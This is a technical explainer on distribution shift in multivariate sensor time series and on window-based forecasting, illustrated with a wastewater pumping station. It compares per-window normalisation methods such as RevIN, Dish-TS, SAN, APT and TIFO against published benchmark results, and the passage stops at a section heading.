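# Distribution shift in multivariate time series, and why models built on fixed-length windows fail under it

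## Sensor streams, windows and the kinds of change

A multivariate time series is a record of several quantities measured together repeatedly over time, such as the pressure, flow and vibration of a pump every second. Engineers fit models to these records to forecast the next minutes or days, recognise what state a machine is in, or raise an alarm when something breaks. Most of these models take as input a window containing a fixed number of the most recent readings. Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the data used to train a model and that of the data it receives in use. Pumps wear and technicians recalibrate sensors, so a forecasting model that was accurate in March may make large errors by October.

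The usual training procedure treats past and future data as independent draws from one distribution, as Wu, Teng and colleagues (2025) point out in their survey, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Time Series*. Sensor data violate both parts of that assumption, since neighbouring readings depend on each other and the process behind them changes.

### A pumping station

A wastewater pumping station makes a good example because its normal behaviour is so regular. Sewage runs into a sump. When the level reaches an upper mark a pump starts, and when the level has dropped to a lower mark the pump stops. Eshkofti, Sandberg and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling and Physics-Enhanced Fault Detection in Wastewater Pump Stations*, built a simulator of a station with three pumps and checked it against 26 days of one-second records from Stockholm. The first pump starts at 1.6 metres, all pumps stop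 at 0.5 metres, and the sump has a cross-section $A$ of 8 square metres. The level $\ell$ follows from a mass balance:

$$A\,\frac{d\ell}{dt} = q_{\text{in}} - q_{\text{out}}$$

The sump holds 8.8 cubic metres between the two marks. At the median inflow of 0.016 cubic metres a second, it fills in about nine minutes. A pump that discharges 200 cubic metres an hour, roughly the outflow in one of their simulations, then empties it in a little under four. The cycle repeats about every 13 minutes, and its length changes with the inflow.

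Suppose the station has three sensors on the outlet pipe, for pressure, flow and vibration. While the pump rests, flow and vibration stay near zero and the pressure is steady. All three jump each time the pump starts. Real installations often record many more variables. The hydraulic pump in *LSTM VS. Feed-Forward Autoencoders for Unsupervised Fault Detection in Hydraulic Pumps* (2026) produced readings of 52 variables every minute for several months, during which maintenance staff logged seven faults lasting from a few hours to several days.

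### Cutting the stream into windows

Write $x_t \in \mathbb{R}^D$ for the readings of $D$ sensors at time step $t$. In the notation of Fan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Frequency Derivative Learning for Non-stationary Time Series Forecasting*, the input window of length $L$ at time $t$ is

$$X_t = (x_{t-L},\, x_{t-L+1},\, \dots,\, x_{t-1}),$$

a table of $L$ rows and $D$ columns. The stride $s$ is the number of steps from the start of one window to the start of the next. With $s = L$ the windows lie end to end, and with $s < L$ they overlap. A record of $T$ steps yields $\lfloor (T-L)/s \rfloor + 1$ full windows. One day at the station has 86,400 steps, so 15-minute windows ($L = 900$) number 96 when they are disjoint and 85,501 at a stride of one. If some readings are left over at the end, one remedy is to pad the last window by repeating its final value, as *Benchmarking Unsupervised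 Strategies for Anomaly Detection in Multivariate Time Series* (2025) does.

### Three tasks

In forecasting, a model $f_\theta : \mathbb{R}^{L \times D} \to \mathbb{R}^{H \times D}$ maps an input window to the next $H$ steps, called the horizon. At the station, it might take the last 15 minutes of readings and predict pressure and flow for the next five. Once those five minutes have passed, the sensors have recorded the true values, so no one has to label them.

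Classification assigns each window one of a fixed set of labels, such as "pump at rest", "one pump running" or "partly blocked". People have to supply the labels for training and inspect the pump again to check whether the labels are still right.

A reconstruction-based anomaly detector needs no fault labels. It learns to reproduce windows from normal operation, on the assumption that it will reproduce unfamiliar patterns badly. For a single sensor, the squared error at time $i$ in the window that starts at $j$ is $e_i^{(j)} = (x_i - \hat{x}_i^{(j)})^2$, where $x_i$ is the reading and $\hat{x}_i^{(j)}$ is its reconstruction. The anomaly score is the average of these errors over all windows that contain $i$, and the detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Because the score measures how unfamiliar a pattern is, a harmless new way of running a pump can raise it as much as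 a fault does.

Several recent benchmarks score detectors only on disjoint windows, so each reading is reconstructed once. *Disjoint or Overlapping?* (Coulaud, Akbarinia and Masseglia, 2026) compares this with a stride of one. Overlap improved detection for every model tested, by up to 28% on average, and sometimes changed which method performed best. The experiments used single-sensor series, with the whole record available in advance. Overlap also requires more computation, which grows in proportion to $L/s$.

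### Two lengths with one name

Papers use the word "window" for two different lengths. One is the input window, the $L$ steps the model receives at once. The other is the training history, the span of past data from which engineers fit the model or set its threshold. The station's forecaster might have an input window of 15 minutes and a training history of three months, nearly eight million time steps. Choosing either length involves guessing how long the process will stay the same, but on different time scales.

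Anyone who chooses an input window of $L$ steps assumes that all of them still bear on the next $H$. Too short a window leaves out what the forecast needs. If a series repeats exactly every 100 steps, a linear model with a 100-step window can forecast it without error by copying the value from one period back, but a 96-step window does not contain that value. Yet 96 steps is the conventional length in forecasting benchmarks, and *Simple Feedfoward Neural Networks are Almost All You Need* (2025) criticises recent studies for keeping to it when the best length differs from model to model. Too long a window can also hurt. In *LETS Forecast* (2025), errors on three public datasets fell as the input window grew to about 512 steps and rose beyond that. The paper attributes the rise to distribution shift between the oldest and most recent steps. That is plausible, though a longer window also gives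 the model more inputs to fit from the same data, which could produce a similar curve.

Training on old windows assumes that the process that produced them has not changed. *Which Past Matters?* (2026), a study of share prices, describes choosing the length of the training history as a trade-off between having more observations and having relevant ones. The learning-theory bounds that Wu and colleagues review contain a similar trade-off. They limit a model's future error by its training error plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows but also depends on the discrepancy between the training and future distributions. Three more months of data enlarge the sample but may also increase the discrepancy. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) reports an experiment that shows both effects. After a change, the anomaly detector with the shortest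 training history (100 samples) adapted faster than the one with the longest (2,000), but the latter ended up more accurate.

No choice of window removes the difficulty entirely. In *The Window Dilemma*, Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026) argue that any finite stretch of past data is at best an approximation of the current process. They give the example of a signal whose mean climbs in small steps from 0 to 10. Splitting the record in the middle gives two halves whose averages differ by only about 5, half the actual change, and an analyst cannot tell from the record where a better split would be.

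### Stationarity

The formal version of "stays the same" is stationarity. A process with finite variance is weakly stationary if its mean is constant and the covariance between two readings depends only on the lag $k$ between them:

$$\mathbb{E}[x_t] = \mu, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(x_t,\, x_{t+k}) = \Gamma(k) \qquad \text{for all } t.$$

For $D$ sensors, $\Gamma(k)$ is a $D \times D$ matrix. Its diagonal describes how each sensor's readings relate to its own past, including any rhythm, and the other entries describe how the sensors move together. A change in level, spread, rhythm or the relation between pressure and flow breaks weak stationarity. Strict stationarity is a stronger condition, which requires the whole joint distribution of any stretch of readings to be the same wherever the stretch begins. A weakly stationary process can still shift, for instance if brief spikes become rarer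 and larger while the variance stays the same.

Few sensor streams pass either test. More sewage arrives at eight in the morning than at three at night, so the station's mean depends on the time of day. One Tuesday may still be much like the next, and statisticians call a process cyclostationary if its statistics repeat in this way. Engineers have only one record per station, so they estimate $\mu$ and $\Gamma$ by averaging over time. These averages are trustworthy only if the process is ergodic, meaning that a single long record passes through everything the process normally does. A record of three dry months is not enough, because it contains no wet weather.

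### What can change

Let $X$ be the input window and $Y$ what the model should return for it, a future or a label. Their joint distribution splits into two factors, $P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$, and either can move. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, distinguish three shifts, writing $\mathcal{I}$ for a set of sensors or sites and $\mathcal{T}$ for a period:

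- Temporal shift, where the inputs change over time: $P_X^{\mathcal{I},\,\mathcal{T}_{\text{train}}} \neq P_X^{\mathcal{I},\,\mathcal{T}_{\text{test}}}$. Their example is a road sensor whose average traffic moves between the training and the test period.
- Spatial shift, where the inputs differ between sensors or sites in the same period: $P_X^{\mathcal{I}_{\text{train}},\,\mathcal{T}} \neq P_X^{\mathcal{I}_{\text{test}},\,\mathcal{T}}$. Two solar installations can produce similar daily curves at very different scales.
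- Conditional shift, where the same input leads to something else: $P_{Y \mid X}^{\mathcal{I},\,\mathcal{T}} \neq P_{Y \mid X}^{\mathcal{I}',\,\mathcal{T}'}$. They show an electricity customer with nearly identical past windows and different futures.

Fan and colleagues define shift more strictly, as a difference between any two segments of length $L$. Taken literally, this definition makes every morning rush a shift. Comparing whole periods is closer to what matters in use, since a model trained on many mornings is unlikely to fail on the next one.

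An ageing pressure sensor at the pumping station is enough to cause a temporal shift. *Not all those who drift are lost* (Hurst, Kalinichev and colleagues, 2025), which deals with dissolved-oxygen sensors, describes a sensor's output as $\beta_0 + \beta_1 y$ plus noise, where $y$ is the true quantity, $\beta_0$ the baseline and $\beta_1$ the sensitivity. As the sensor ages, both coefficients drift, so the readings change even when the true quantity does not. (The paper distinguishes this from environmental drift, as when warmth alters the output of a humidity sensor although the humidity is constant.) A spatial shift can be present from the day a second station opens, if a deeper sump and a longer pipe make it run at a different pressure from the first station.

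The pump's physics illustrates conditional shift. At a given speed, pressure and flow obey two curves, one for the pump, $p = a_0 - a_1 q - a_2 q^2$, and one for the pipe, $p = p_0 + k q^2$, and the station runs where they cross. Sludge in the pipe raises $k$. Flow falls and pressure rises, but the new operating point still lies on the pump's curve, so a model that has learned this curve and infers pressure from flow stays correct on unfamiliar inputs. Wear lowers the pump's curve, so pressure is lower at a given flow and the model is wrong. A model fitted while the pump's speed varied and the pipe stayed clean has instead learned the pipe's curve, so it stays correct under wear but fails when sludge builds up. Whether a fault counts as conditional shift depends on the model's inputs and outputs.

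The kind of change also depends on the window. A five-minute input window that falls entirely within the nine minutes of filling shows only a pump at rest, whatever the pump's condition. If wear has cut the discharge by a quarter, the run that follows lasts nearly six minutes instead of under four, so the same input has a different future. A 15-minute window would have included at least part of the previous run and some trace of the wear.

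Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, note that a change in $P(X)$ can show up in unlabelled data, whereas detecting a change in $P(Y \mid X)$ typically takes labels. They add that the categories overlap. With the ageing pressure sensor, for example, a reading that used to indicate a clogged pipe may now come from a clean one, so for a classifier of blockages the conditional distribution has changed as well.

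### How a change unfolds

Drift is distribution shift that develops over time within one stream. Cerqueira and colleagues describe a drift by its start $d_s$, its end $d_e$ and its width $d_e - d_s$.

A sudden drift has width zero. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which estimates quality measurements in chip production from sensor data, lists process adjustments and maintenance among the causes. A new operating mode can be a more drastic change. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's fact sheet *Sewers, Lift Station*, variable-speed pumps match their discharge to the inflow, which holds the water level nearly constant and reduces the number of starts and stops. A station that converts to them may lose its 13-minute cycle in an afternoon. The 15-minute input window contains no data from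 the old regime after 15 minutes, but the training history takes three months to clear. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that a sliding history of $W$ steps is free of the old regime only after exactly $W$ steps.

Gradual drift takes time, and ageing equipment is the standard cause. The term commonly covers two kinds of change. In gradual drift in the strict sense, the old and new behaviour alternate and the new one becomes more frequent, $P_t = (1 - s(t))\,P_A + s(t)\,P_B$ with $s$ rising from 0 to 1, as when a replacement pump takes over more and more of the cycles. In incremental drift, a single behaviour changes continuously, as when an impeller wears. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) notes that some researchers treat incremental drift as a variant of gradual drift. If a mean moves at a constant rate, its average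 over a sliding history of $W$ steps lags the current mean by about $W/2$ steps, so the station's three-month average is always about six weeks out of date.

In recurring drift, an earlier state returns. *Investigating the Suitability of Concept Drift Detection for Detecting Leakages* (2024) analyses a water network whose pressure follows daily, weekly and seasonal patterns. Comparing one week with another accounts for the daily and weekly patterns, but seasonal changes still appear over longer spans. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) objects to counting such changes as drift, because summers are always warmer than winters and the change is therefore a foreseeable part of the process. That is true of the process, but a model whose 15-minute inputs carry no date and whose training history covers only one winter cannot foresee the summer. If the history is limited to three months, it will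 no longer include that winter when the next one arrives.

### Where fixed windows fail

These changes affect a window-based model in four ways. First, the level or spread of a signal can move, so the mean and standard deviation computed once from the training data no longer fit. This is why many forecasters now rescale each input window by its own mean and standard deviation (instance normalisation). Second, the time scale can change. If the pumping cycle stretches from 13 minutes to 30, no 15-minute window holds a whole cycle, and rescaling the values does not help. *TIFO* (Piao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a change in a signal's dominant frequencies can persist after its mean and variance have been normalised. Third, relations between sensors can change while each signal stays within its usual range. For example, a worn pump may deliver a flow and a pressure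 that are each normal but do not normally occur together. Fourth, the training history can be outdated, so that the window is adequate but the parameters or the alarm threshold reflect how the station used to run.

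## Changes of level and scale, and normalising each window

The simplest distribution shift is a signal that moves to a new level. Take a pressure sensor whose readings had a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5 during training. Neural networks train best on inputs centred on zero with a spread near one. Engineers therefore usually subtract the training mean and divide by the training standard deviation before the model, and reverse both steps after it:

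$$\tilde{x} = \frac{x - 50}{5}, \qquad \hat{y} = 5\, f_\theta(\tilde{x}) + 50.$$

Almost every training input then lies between −3 and 3. If a recalibration moves the readings to around 70, the model receives values near 4. Such values almost never occurred in the training data, so training did little to determine how the model responds to them.

Even a model that extrapolates smoothly makes errors here. Suppose it has learned that deviations from the mean of 50 shrink by a tenth at each step. From a reading of 70, it forecasts 68 for the next step, about 62 for the fifth and 50 in the long run, but the sensor's readings have permanently shifted away from that level.

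### Reversible instance normalisation

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*, replaced the two training constants with statistics of the input window itself. Their method, RevIN, wraps around any forecasting model, which this literature calls the backbone. It treats each sensor and each window separately, in five steps:

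1. Compute the mean $\mu_x$ and standard deviation $\sigma_x$ of the $L$ readings in the window.
2. Subtract $\mu_x$ from every reading and divide by $\sigma_x$.
3. Multiply by a learned number $\alpha$ and add a learned number $\beta$, which are the same for all windows.
4. Let the backbone forecast the horizon from the result.
5. Undo the third step, then multiply by $\sigma_x$ and add $\mu_x$.

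As a formula, with $f_\theta$ for the backbone:

$$\hat{y} = \sigma_x\,\frac{f_\theta\!\left(\alpha\,\dfrac{x-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}+\beta\right)-\beta}{\alpha}+\mu_x.$$

A window that fluctuates around 70 now enters the backbone as values around zero, as windows around 50 did in training. Ignoring $\alpha$ and $\beta$, an output of 0.4 becomes a forecast of 72. Restoring the level and scale in the last step matters as much as removing them. DAIN, a method from 2019, also rescaled each window using factors computed from that window, but it did not return the forecasts to the window's level.

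RevIN quickly became popular. Berthelier and colleagues counted 1,322 citations of it in March 2026, compared with 301 for DAIN and fewer than 200 for each of two successors. Almost all mainstream forecasters use RevIN, according to *PAMod* (2026).

### An exact repair for some shifts

RevIN does more than bring inputs into a familiar range. It guarantees that a forecaster handles certain shifts exactly as well as the original data. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, state the guarantee as a proposition. It covers every forecaster that normalises the window, applies a function $g$ to the result and then restores the level and scale:

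$$z = \frac{x-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}, \qquad f(x) = \mu_x + \sigma_x\, g(z).$$

The standard deviation must be above zero, and $g$ can be any function at all. RevIN has this form, since $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the backbone together make up $g$. The proposition is that for every $a > 0$ and every $b$,

$$f(ax+b) = a\,f(x) + b.$$

The property is called affine equivariance, and the proof takes two steps. Multiplying all readings by $a$ and adding $b$ changes the mean to $a\mu_x+b$ and the standard deviation to $a\sigma_x$. The normalised window therefore stays the same:

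$$\frac{(ax+b)-(a\mu_x+b)}{a\sigma_x} = \frac{x-\mu_x}{\sigma_x} = z.$$

Since $g$ receives the same $z$ as before, it returns the same output, and the restoration gives

$$f(ax+b) = (a\mu_x+b) + a\sigma_x\,g(z) = a\,\big(\mu_x+\sigma_x\,g(z)\big) + b = a\,f(x)+b. \qquad \blacksquare$$

With several sensors the argument holds for each one separately, so each may have its own $a$ and $b$.

If the whole signal moves up by 20, in both the window and the horizon, the forecast also moves up by 20 and the error doesn't change. If the signal doubles, the absolute error doubles and the relative error stays the same. An ageing sensor whose baseline and sensitivity have drifted produces this kind of change, provided that both stay nearly constant over one window and its horizon. So does a second pumping station that runs at a higher pressure with the same rhythm. However, RevIN still forecasts the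 sensor's readings, and does not recover the true pressure behind a faulty sensor.

Bishi and colleagues checked the property on two released pretrained forecasters, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, which normalise their inputs internally. Doubling a real window doubled Chronos-2's forecast to the last bit. Adding 1,000 changed its average error by 0.78%, which they put down to low-precision arithmetic. For TimesFM the largest relative deviation was below $2 \times 10^{-7}$. (The property also explains why a severity measure computed on raw readings can give a high score to a harmless shift.)

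The standard deviation needs a safeguard when a window is nearly constant. A flow sensor reads almost exactly zero while the pump is off, and dividing by a standard deviation near zero turns trivial noise into huge inputs. Implementations such as the one in *How Much Can Time-related Features Enhance Time Series Forecasting?* (2024) divide by $\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\epsilon}$ with a small constant $\epsilon$, which makes the equivariance under scaling approximate for windows that barely vary. Berthelier and colleagues removed constant windows from their datasets, but an operator cannot do that with a pump that is off most of the time.

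### A jump inside the window

The proof assumes that the shift covers the whole window. A real jump enters the window at its newest end and takes $L$ steps to cross it. Let the signal jump from 50 to 70, with a standard deviation of 5 on either side, and let $p$ be the share of the window recorded after the jump. Then

$$\mu_x = 50 + 20p, \qquad \sigma_x^2 = 25 + 400\,p(1-p).$$

When the jump is in the middle, $p = 0.5$. The window's mean is 60, which is 10 above the old level and 10 below the present one, and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{125} \approx 11.2$ instead of 5.

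How much of this becomes forecast error depends on the backbone. For a linear backbone with weights $w_i$, the standard deviation cancels and the forecast is

$$\hat{y} = \sum_i w_i x_i + \Big(1-\sum_i w_i\Big)\mu_x.$$

Normalisation thus gives the window's mean whatever weight the backbone leaves over. The model from the beginning of this section, in which deviations shrink by a tenth per step, puts a weight of $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ on the latest reading when it forecasts the fifth step, so the remaining 0.41 goes to the mean. If the latest reading is 70, its forecasts develop as follows:

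| Share of the window after the jump | Window mean | Gap to the present level | Window standard deviation | Forecast for the fifth step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| just after the jump | 50 | 20 | 5.0 | 61.8 |
| 25% | 55 | 15 | 10.0 | 63.9 |
| 50% | 60 | 10 | 11.2 | 65.9 |
| 75% | 65 | 5 | 10.0 | 68.0 |
| 100% | 70 | 0 | 5.0 | 70.0 |

Just after the jump, RevIN gives the same forecast as normalising with the old training constants. The forecast then improves in proportion to the share of the window recorded after the jump, and is fully right only when the jump has left the window. That takes 15 minutes for the pumping station's window of 900 one-second readings, four days for a window of 96 hourly readings and three weeks for one of 504 hourly readings.

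The inflated standard deviation also harms the forecasts of a nonlinear backbone. Normalisation shrinks ordinary fluctuations to less than half their usual size, and if the backbone forecasts its usual swing of one standard deviation, the restoration turns this into a swing of 11 rather than 5. The backbone can learn to recognise a step in the window and continue from the new level, but only if the training data contain enough steps.

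A shorter window recovers sooner, but at the pumping station a five-minute window has a mean flow of zero while the sump fills and a high mean while the pump runs, so normalisation would treat every phase of an ordinary cycle as a change of level.

Steady drift causes a related error. If the level rises by $r$ per step, the average of the horizon lies $r(L+H)/2$ above the average of the window, so the restored mean is too low, and the error grows along the horizon. *FreqLite* (2026) therefore uses a small trainable module to adjust the restored statistics at each step of the horizon, and a gate to control how much the model relies on them, if at all. *Inner-Instance Normalization for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) corrects each time step of the window with separate coefficients after the usual normalisation. This suits drift that looks similar in every window better than a jump that can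 occur at any position.

Robust statistics are another option. *NoRIN* (2026) cites an analysis in which the median and the median absolute deviation prevented catastrophic failures on data with extreme values. After a jump in level, the median would stay near the old level until about half the window came from after the jump, then switch to the new level. This would roughly halve the recovery time, but forecasts before the switch would be worse than with the mean.

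### When the level predicts the future

Equivariance can cause errors even when the whole window has shifted, because an equivariant forecaster must give two windows of the same shape forecasts of the same shape, whatever their levels. This is wrong wherever the level itself helps determine what comes next.

In the pumping station's sump, for example, the level rises by 0.12 metres a minute at the median inflow until the pump starts at 1.6 metres. In one two-minute input window the level rises from 0.70 to 0.94 metres, and in another from 1.30 to 1.54. Normalising each window turns both into the same straight line. After the first window, the level keeps rising for about five more minutes. After the second, it reaches 1.6 metres in 30 seconds, the pump starts and the level falls. No backbone can get both right, because it receives the same input for both. Standard normalisation with fixed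 constants would have kept the two windows distinct.

Berthelier and colleagues make the same argument with a signal that saturates at an upper limit, such as the level in a full tank. RevIN assumes that the normalised future depends only on the normalised window, $p(\tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x}, x) = p(\tilde{y} \mid \tilde{x})$, and a physical limit violates this assumption. Window length also matters, because a 15-minute window at the pumping station usually contains a whole cycle, including the highest and lowest levels, so the backbone can estimate how close the current level is to the mark even after normalisation.

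One remedy is to remove only part of each window's local statistics. *Three-Stage Learning Unlocks Strong Performance in Simple Models* (2026) proposes α-RevIN, which uses a fixed strength to set how much is removed, and compares versions that remove only the mean or only the standard deviation. Any such setting is a compromise, because the level information left in the input can again push it outside the range the backbone was trained on.

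### Which parts of RevIN help

Berthelier and colleagues tested the components separately in March 2026. Their backbone was PatchTST, a transformer that reads a series in short segments. They trained it on three public datasets (electricity customers, solar installations and road traffic sensors) and one synthetic one, with windows of 168 or 504 steps and horizons of 24 to 504 on the real data. They kept the architecture and training settings the same for every test and averaged most results over five random seeds. The main test used both new dates and customers or sensors absent from training, so it combined temporal and spatial shift.

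They compared four treatments: standard normalisation with one mean and one standard deviation for the whole training set, complete RevIN, RevIN without the learned $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and RevIN with a different training loss. The numbers are mean squared errors, which are comparable only within a row:

| Dataset | Window–horizon | Standard | RevIN | RevIN without α and β | RevIN, loss in normalised space |
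|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 168–24 | 23.55 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Electricity | 504–504 | 23.04 | 1.22 | 1.23 | 0.87 |
| Solar | 168–24 | 2.35 | 1.31 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Solar | 504–504 | 3.59 | 2.13 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| Traffic | 168–24 | 6.51 | 7.30 | 7.30 | 7.27 |
| Traffic | 504–504 | 6.99 | 8.28 | 8.29 | 8.25 |

On Electricity, RevIN cut the error by a factor of about 25 at the shortest setting. Much of this reduction comes from differences between customers rather than changes over time. A factory and a flat use very different amounts of power, so one pair of normalising constants cannot suit both. When the test used new dates but customers seen in training, the error was 20.56 with standard normalisation and 8.52 with RevIN, a factor of 2.4. With the same kind of test, the linear forecaster DLinear as the backbone and a 504-step window, the gap shrank to 18.55 with standard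 normalisation and 17.00 with RevIN. The comparison also omits an obvious alternative, normalising each customer seen in training by that customer's own training mean and standard deviation.

On Traffic, RevIN raised the error by 12 to 18%. The paper suggests that this happened because normalising each window moved the training and test data further apart. The evidence for that is weak. The energy distance (a measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the two periods rose from 0.32 for the raw data to 0.92 after instance normalisation, but this distance depends on the units of the data. Standard normalisation, which only changes the units, raised it to 1.39. Compared with that figure, instance normalisation brought the two Traffic periods closer together. It moved the two Electricity periods further apart, from 0.05 to 0.64, although it helped there. A likelier explanation is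 that the road sensors' levels changed little, so there was little to correct, while the backbone lost useful information about how busy each road was.

The learned numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$ made no difference beyond the second decimal place. In *APT*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2025) found the same with four other backbones on four datasets, where including $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed the average squared error by at most 0.004.

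The reason is that RevIN applies $\alpha$ and $\beta$ before the backbone and cancels them afterwards. They were meant to learn a typical difference between window and horizon, for instance that the horizon's mean usually lies $\delta$ window standard deviations above the window's. But for the final forecast to have the right mean, the backbone's output must have mean $\beta + \alpha\delta$, so the backbone has to learn $\delta$ anyway. Berthelier and colleagues therefore added a second, separate pair of numbers at the output. This reduced the error by about 15% on synthetic data with a constant $\delta$, but did not work on real data, where $\delta$ varies over time and between customers.

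The choice of loss had a larger effect. RevIN normally compares the restored forecast with the true values. Computing the loss before restoration, against a future normalised by the window's statistics, lowered the Electricity error from 0.93 to 0.59. The two losses differ only in how they weight the windows:

$$(y-\hat{y})^2 = \sigma_x^2\left(\frac{y-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}-\frac{\hat{y}-\mu_x}{\sigma_x}\right)^2.$$

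The ordinary loss multiplies each window's normalised error by $\sigma_x^2$, so a customer whose consumption fluctuates ten times as much counts a hundred times as much in training. With the normalised loss, all windows count equally. Berthelier and colleagues hypothesise that this explains the gain from the normalised loss, which fits the large gain for the very unequal electricity customers and the negligible gain on Solar and Traffic. Surprisingly, the normalised loss did better even when they scored the models by ordinary squared error.

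### What the successors change

Most successors address either the lost information or the assumption that the horizon has the same mean and standard deviation as the window.

**Non-stationary Transformers** (2022) still normalises the input, but gives the backbone some access to the statistics that normalisation removes. A transformer computes a score for each pair of positions in the window by multiplying two linear functions of the input, then turns the scores into attention weights. Dividing the input by $\sigma_x$ divides the scores by $\sigma_x^2$ (setting the mean aside), so a calm and a turbulent window of the same shape get identical weights. *TimeSieve* (2024) calls the result over-stationarisation, in which the model can no longer pick up dependencies that belong to the non-stationary series. Non-stationary Transformers therefore learns correction factors that adjust the attention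 weights. *TTCD* (2026), which uses the mechanism to discover causal relations, derives such factors from the raw input and multiplies the attention values by them.

The measured benefit of this method is small. *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (Zhao, Liu and Prakash, 2025) compared methods for handling distribution shift on one backbone, the transformer Crossformer. On weekly counts of influenza-like illness, the squared error was 0.781 with this method and 0.815 with RevIN. On daily exchange rates, RevIN was slightly better, with an error of 0.475 compared with 0.484. The method also works only with backbones that use attention.

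**Dish-TS** uses different statistics for the window and the horizon. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dish-TS*, train two small networks that both read the window. One returns a level $\varphi_b$ and a scale $\xi_b$ for the input, the other a level $\varphi_h$ and a scale $\xi_h$ for the future:

$$\hat{y} = \xi_h\, f_\theta\!\left(\frac{x-\varphi_b}{\xi_b}\right)+\varphi_h.$$

In the simplest version, each level is a learned weighted sum of the readings, passed through a mild nonlinearity. Each scale is the root mean square deviation of the window from the corresponding level. An extra term in the training loss pulls $\varphi_h$ towards the true mean of the horizon.

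When a jump is in the middle of the window, weights concentrated on recent readings can put $\varphi_h$ at 70 straight away. The scale then gets worse, because the older half of the window lies 20 below this level, so $\xi_h = \sqrt{25 + 200} = 15$, three times the true value. A learned level also loses the guarantee for a uniform shift, since adding $b$ to all readings moves it by $b$ only if its weights happen to sum to one. A network trained on levels around 50 may therefore misjudge a level of 70.

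The Dish-TS paper reports that adding the method to a backbone improved forecasts by an average of 28.6% for one variable and 21.9% for several. Later comparisons with RevIN are less favourable. Li and colleagues tested both methods on iTransformer, a backbone that applies attention across sensors instead of time steps. On exchange rates, they measured errors of 0.496 with Dish-TS and 0.468 with RevIN. On hourly transformer temperatures (ETTh2), the errors were 0.587 and 0.421. Zhao and colleagues left Dish-TS out of their main comparison because it was unstable on single target variables.

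**SAN**, also from 2023, divides the window into slices and normalises each by its own mean and standard deviation. A small network predicts the statistics of the future slices from those of the past ones, and SAN uses these predictions to restore the forecast's level and scale. This deals with the jump more directly. If the jump falls between two slices, the slices before it have a mean of 50, those after it have a mean of 70, and all have a standard deviation of 5. If it falls inside a slice, only that slice mixes the two regimes. The remaining difficulty is that the small network has to predict whether a new level will last.

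Whether SAN beats RevIN depends on the backbone and the data. On exchange rates, SAN reduced the error from 0.475 to 0.415 with Crossformer in tests by Zhao and colleagues. Li and colleagues found that it reduced the error from 0.587 to 0.410 with Informer, an older transformer, but raised it from 0.468 to 0.499 with iTransformer. With SparseTSF, a very small linear model, SAN raised the error from 0.427 to 0.564 on another set of electrical transformer temperatures (ETTh1). These results are too mixed to make SAN a general replacement for RevIN, but it is worth trying on one's own data.

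**APT**, by Li and colleagues, keeps RevIN's $\alpha$ and $\beta$ but computes them afresh for each window from the time of day and the day of the week at the start of the window and at the end of the horizon. It represents each timestamp as a vector, finds the most similar entries in a small learned library of prototypes, and converts their weighted average into $\alpha$ and $\beta$. These steps use 1,500 to 5,000 parameters in total. They give the backbone some information about where the window lies in the daily and weekly cycles, which normalisation may have removed.

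With iTransformer and RevIN, adding APT lowered the squared error from 0.468 to 0.416 on exchange rates and from 0.421 to 0.393 on ETTh2. With SparseTSF and RevIN, it left the error on Traffic unchanged at 0.445. For the daily exchange rates, APT received only the day of the week, and it is hard to see how that could predict a currency's level up to 720 days ahead. The additional training phase may account for part of the gain. Without that phase, iTransformer's error on exchange rates at a horizon of 336 days rose from 0.445 to 0.785. Calendar information helps with shifts that follow the calendar, such as the morning inflow at a pumping station, but not with irregular faults such as a sticking valve.

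**TIFO** looks beyond the mean and standard deviation to the frequencies in a signal. Subtracting the mean removes the component at frequency zero, and dividing by the standard deviation scales all the others by the same factor, so their relative strengths stay as they were. Fan and colleagues, in the 2024 paper on frequency derivatives, had already criticised normalisation methods for using only the zero frequency. In TIFO, Piao and colleagues first compute the amplitude $A_i(k)$ of each frequency $k$ in every training window $i$, and from these a stability score:

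$$S(k) = \frac{\text{mean of } A_i(k) \text{ over all training windows}}{\text{standard deviation of } A_i(k) \text{ over all training windows}}.$$

A frequency with a high score has a similar strength in all windows. Two small networks turn the scores into weights for the real and imaginary parts of each component. The method multiplies each window's components by these weights, transforms the result back into a time series and passes it to the backbone.

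The TIFO abstract reports error reductions of 33.3% and 55.3% on ETTm2, a set of electrical transformer temperatures recorded every 15 minutes, compared with backbones that have no treatment for shift. The 55.3% is for iTransformer, whose error fell from 0.633 to 0.283. With RevIN, which many implementations of iTransformer already include, the error was 0.294, so TIFO improves on RevIN by about 4%. The improvement over RevIN was larger on Electricity, where the error fell from 0.205 to 0.169, and about 1% on Traffic.

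One control experiment casts doubt on the explanation for these gains. Replacing the stability scores with random numbers raised iTransformer's mean absolute error on ETTh1 from 0.389 to 0.401 at a horizon of 96 steps, an increase smaller than the reported spread of about 0.02 in each result. The trainable filter may matter more than the scores meant to guide it. The weights are also the same for every window after training, so they cannot respond to a frequency that becomes unstable later.

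*NoRIN* points out that methods based on a mean and a standard deviation only shift and rescale the data, so they cannot change the shape of its distribution. If a vibration sensor produces mostly small readings and a few large spikes, the normalised readings are just as lopsided. *NoRIN* instead uses a nonlinear mapping that preserves the order of the readings and can be reversed after the forecast.

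### Conditional shift remains

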